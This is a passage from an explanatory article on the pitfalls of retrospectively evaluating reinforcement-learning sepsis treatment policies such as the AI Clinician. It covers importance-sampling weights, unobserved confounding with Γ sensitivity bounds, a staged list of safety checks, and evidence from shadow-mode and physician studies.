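They explain the zero-drug score convincingly, but in doing so they concede that the estimator can rate a dangerous policy above the doctors. Their defence of the AI Clinician is weaker, because any policy's estimate depends on the patients who received what it recommends, and those patients can be unusually healthy even if the recommendation is a drug. For example, the estimate for a policy of small vasopressor doses would come from patients who needed only small doses. However, Jeter and colleagues did not replicate the original study, since they used a different model and included only patients who had received both drugs.

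The critics also asked how well the model fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But a model built by counting the results of the doctors' treatments should reproduce those results almost automatically. Errors are more likely where the AI Clinician departs from the doctors. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5% of the doctors' decisions matched its recommendation.

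In one disputed case, a patient's blood pressure stayed near 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, well below the usual target of 65, while the doctors hardly raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues replied that conclusions shouldn't be drawn from one patient and suggested that outside factors explained the doctors' behaviour. They are probably right, but if the records omit the reason for this decision, the records may also omit the reasons for thousands of others. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that 4-hour steps are coarse and described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

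### A handful of patients can decide the estimate

Komorowski and colleagues tested how much their result depended on their estimates of the doctors' treatment probabilities. They kept one learned policy fixed and estimated those probabilities from 500 different groupings of the patients. The estimates supported the headline result, with the policy's lower bound above the doctors' upper bound, in only 66.4% of cases.

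Learned policies are also usually deterministic, which leaves most patients with a weight of zero. For this reason, Raghu and colleagues could not easily provide statistical guarantees. For their evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues had their policy give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%.

Softening makes little difference. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time and otherwise pick evenly among the rest. Each step where the doctor's choice matches the recommendation multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, while each mismatch multiplies it by 0.02, which is 99 times less. Over 14 steps, about five of the 79,073 patients would match throughout and carry 87% of the total weight. The effective sample size would be about 6. The 50% assumption is generous, since the doctors' fluid doses alone were close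 to the recommendation only about 36% of the time.

With a mortality of 16.4%, five patients all survive 41% of the time. If they do, most resamples would give a value close to the maximum, and the interval would be high and narrow. The middle half of the AI Clinician's resampled values ran from 84.3 to 87.7, which fits this pattern but does not prove it. Komorowski and colleagues described bootstrap intervals as safe enough for healthcare, citing Hanna and colleagues, who had called such bounds only "semi-safe".

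### A policy that abandons the sickest patients

Nanayakkara and colleagues decided against statistical off-policy evaluation because an obviously bad policy can get a very high score. Their example is a policy that never treats critical patients.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients remain stable, and 16 of them die. The other 200 become critical. Doctors treat all 200 and 80 die, but 180 would die without treatment. If the policy treats stable patients as the doctors do and critical patients not at all, its true mortality is 19.6%, compared with the doctors' 9.6%. Weighted importance sampling gives each stable patient a weight of 1 and each critical patient a weight of 0, so its estimate is 16/800 = 2%. The policy would therefore appear to prevent about four out of five deaths when it would actually double the number. A 95% bootstrap interval runs from about 1% to 3%, because no resample can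 contain an untreated critical patient.

The average weight is 0.8, but it should be close to 1 if the data support is adequate and the doctors' probabilities are correct. This check is more informative than the effective sample size, which looks excellent at 800. Analysts can also compare the weighted sample with all patients, using measurements taken at admission, before treatment could affect them. If severe cases are common in the hospital but rare in the weighted sample, the estimate does not represent the hospital's patients.

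In real records, some critically ill patients go untreated, often because of the unrecorded family decisions mentioned in the previous section. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) cites research in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed a withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A policy could learn from such cases to withdraw vasopressors from patients who want full treatment.

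Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude these cases by removing patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours of that point. But this rule selects patients by outcome. If doctors stopped the drug too early, the rule removes the patients who died and keeps the survivors, which makes stopping look safer than it was.

### When doctors know more than the records

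Off-policy evaluation normally assumes sequential ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how each patient would respond to each treatment. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, write that this assumption is almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown. Doctors look at patients and talk to them, and much of what they learn never enters the record. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) also describes the assumption as probably false for the MIMIC-III sepsis data.

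The resulting error is separate from the one that resampling measures. If $v$ is the true value and $v_\infty$ is what the estimator would give with unlimited records of the same kind, then

$$\hat v - v = (\hat v - v_\infty) + (v_\infty - v)$$

The bootstrap estimates only the size of the first bracket. In the previous section's invented example, the second bracket made a life-saving vasopressor look deadly. A harmful drug given to equally sick patients could produce the same records, and the bootstrap would then give the same interval.

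A sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues extend a standard model for single decisions, which limits that influence to a factor Γ. For any two treatments $a$ and $a'$, and any two values $u$ and $u'$ of the hidden factor,

$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u')}\le\Gamma$$

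where $h$ is the recorded history. With Γ = 2, two patients with identical records could have a 50% and a 67% chance of receiving the drug, since the odds are 1 and 2.

For a single decision, the unknown quantity is how the patients who did not receive a treatment would have fared with it. The worst-case average $\theta$ comes from a lopsided regression on the outcomes $Y$ of the patients who did receive it:

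$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\left[(Y-\theta)_+^2+\Gamma\,(Y-\theta)_-^2\right]$$

The subscripts + and − select outcomes above and below $\theta$, so bad outcomes count Γ times as much. If the outcome is survival or death, this divides the odds of survival by Γ. Reversing the weights gives the best case. Applied to the vasopressor example, the method gives these ranges for mortality:

| Γ | Everyone gets the drug | Nobody gets the drug |
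|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 28.4% to 42.1% | 11.6% to 21.8% |
| 3 | 25.7% to 46.6% | 10.2% to 26.6% |
| 6 | 22.6% to 53.2% | 8.6% to 35.9% |

The true figures are 25% with the drug and 35% without. At Γ = 2, withholding the drug still looks better, and the ranges start to overlap when Γ is just below 3. The right Γ in this example is 36, because doctors gave the drug to 90% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Analysts cannot determine the right Γ from the records, but they can get a rough idea of plausible values by hiding a recorded measurement, such as blood lactate, and checking how strongly it had influenced treatment.

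The distortions can multiply over a sequence of decisions, so a factor of 1.2 at each of 18 decisions could grow to about 27. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden factor affects only one decision and use ordinary importance weights for the others. In their example, undiagnosed heart failure might delay antibiotics at the first decision, and later treatment follows standard protocols. In simulated sepsis patients, they compared policies that differed only in that first decision. Their bound remained informative at meaningful levels of confounding, while a simpler bound became almost useless even when confounding was negligible.

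The assumption that unrecorded information affects only one treatment decision is hard to defend for fluids and vasopressors, because doctors adjust both repeatedly and may use such information each time.

### Checks in order of risk

Because any one of these checks can miss a serious fault, a hospital needs several. It makes sense to start with those that expose no patient to the policy:

1. **Data support:** Count how often doctors gave the recommended treatment to similar patients, over whole sequences as well as single steps.
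2. **Effective sample size:** Report it together with the average weight and the condition of the patients who carry the weight.
3. **Trivial policies:** Score "never treat", "always treat" and "never treat critical patients" with the same estimator. If a plainly harmful policy beats the doctors, the estimator cannot vouch for the learned one.
4. **Sensitivity bounds:** Find the Γ at which the policy's advantage disappears, and ask doctors whether hidden factors could be that strong.
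5. **Case review:** Have doctors judge individual recommendations, including those that differ most from recorded care.
6. **Silent running:** Run the system on live patients without showing its advice to the staff treating them.
7. **Prospective trial:** Randomly assign patients or hospitals to care with or without the system, and compare outcomes.

It helps to define dangerous recommendations before the case review. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* by specifying four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment.

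Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, developed a way to score clinicians' reviews of a treatment policy. Three intensive-care consultants saw the histories of ten patients and entered the dose they would give, along with their uncertainty about it. The researchers then checked whether the recorded doses, the AI Clinician's doses and those of their own system, which takes the patient's whole history into account, fell within each consultant's limits.

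| Measure | Recorded dose | AI Clinician | Li's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids: average share of consultants accepting the dose | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Fluids: doses that no consultant accepted | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Vasopressors: average share of consultants accepting the dose | 70% | 47% | 64% |
| Vasopressors: doses that no consultant accepted | 3% | 23% | 3% |

Almost a quarter of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses were not accepted by any of the consultants. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 30 doses of each drug, so the comparison is between roughly seven doses and one. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a policy that improves on doctors must sometimes disagree with them.

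Li and colleagues call their method "shadow mode", although their consultants worked from old records. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes running the system silently on live data in two British hospital trusts, followed by a stage in which doctors see its advice. Live running can expose faults that don't show up in old records. For example, the AI Clinician in the 2018 study used some laboratory results that doctors would not have had when they made the decision.

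In the follow-up study, doctors see the recommended dose and say whether it is appropriate and whether they would change their prescription. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, they also say whether they would intervene if the system were about to give the dose automatically. Their answers should identify the most dangerous recommendations. The study excludes patients who are not receiving full active care, according to Veeva's entry. Doctors at the bedside can identify these patients, who could not be identified from the old records. Neither study is designed to show whether the advice improves survival.

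### What happens after the retrospective estimate

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Only three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, and two used a simulator. The other 45 relied entirely on old records.

Frost and colleagues then compared retrospective estimates with actual performance in virtual patients with diabetes. They were concerned about grouping records into fixed time steps, as 43 of the 50 studies had done, because this can make a cause appear to come after its effect. In real intensive-care records, doctors typically raised a patient's insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading, but grouping made more than 70% of such readings appear to follow the dose.

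In the simulator, every policy trained on 4-hour steps did worse than the policy that produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped data nevertheless predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With the original timings, its predictions were reasonably accurate. The simulated intervals between decisions were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the error could differ in hospital data. Since most sepsis studies also use 4-hour steps, their estimates may contain a similar error.

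*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison involving real doctors. Their system estimates mortality under 12 treatment plans from similar past patients instead of using Q-learning, but they evaluated it with weighted importance sampling, as Komorowski and colleagues had done. On 6,928 patients, they estimated its policy to be worth 2.97 points more than the doctors' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61).

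The system performed worse in complex cases than its average suggested. Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, the difference was −2.98 points (−6.24 to 1.38), significantly worse than for other patients. Severity alone did not explain this, because the system's estimated advantage was about the same for patients with more and less organ failure.

Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex written cases each. The physicians saw one of three types of advice in every case except one, chosen at random, which had no advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

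| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice significantly improved decisions compared with having none. The experts' ratings are consistent with the retrospective warning about complex cases, for which the overall estimate of +2.97 would have been misleading. The single recommendation came closest to helping, although always following it would have made decisions much worse. When it was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring dose, which was much more likely to be optimal than a dose further away. Listing several options, as Liu and colleagues proposed, had almost no effect, and some physicians found conflicting options confusing. These results are based on experts' opinions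 of written cases, so they do not show what would happen to patients.

The AI Clinician generally advised giving less fluid and more vasopressor. Peake and Macdonald tested this general approach in a large trial of emergency patients with septic shock, comparing restricted fluids and earlier vasopressors with more fluids and later vasopressors. The trial found no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors (Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, 2026). Like the vasopressin rule, the AI Clinician could still help by tailoring treatment to each patient, but a general shift towards vasopressors is unlikely to explain the very large benefit in the retrospective estimate.

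A randomised trial of the AI Clinician could test that estimate quickly. If the AI Clinician reduced mortality from 18% to 2%, a trial with about 100 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial would need about 11,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a more believable fall, from 18% to 16%.
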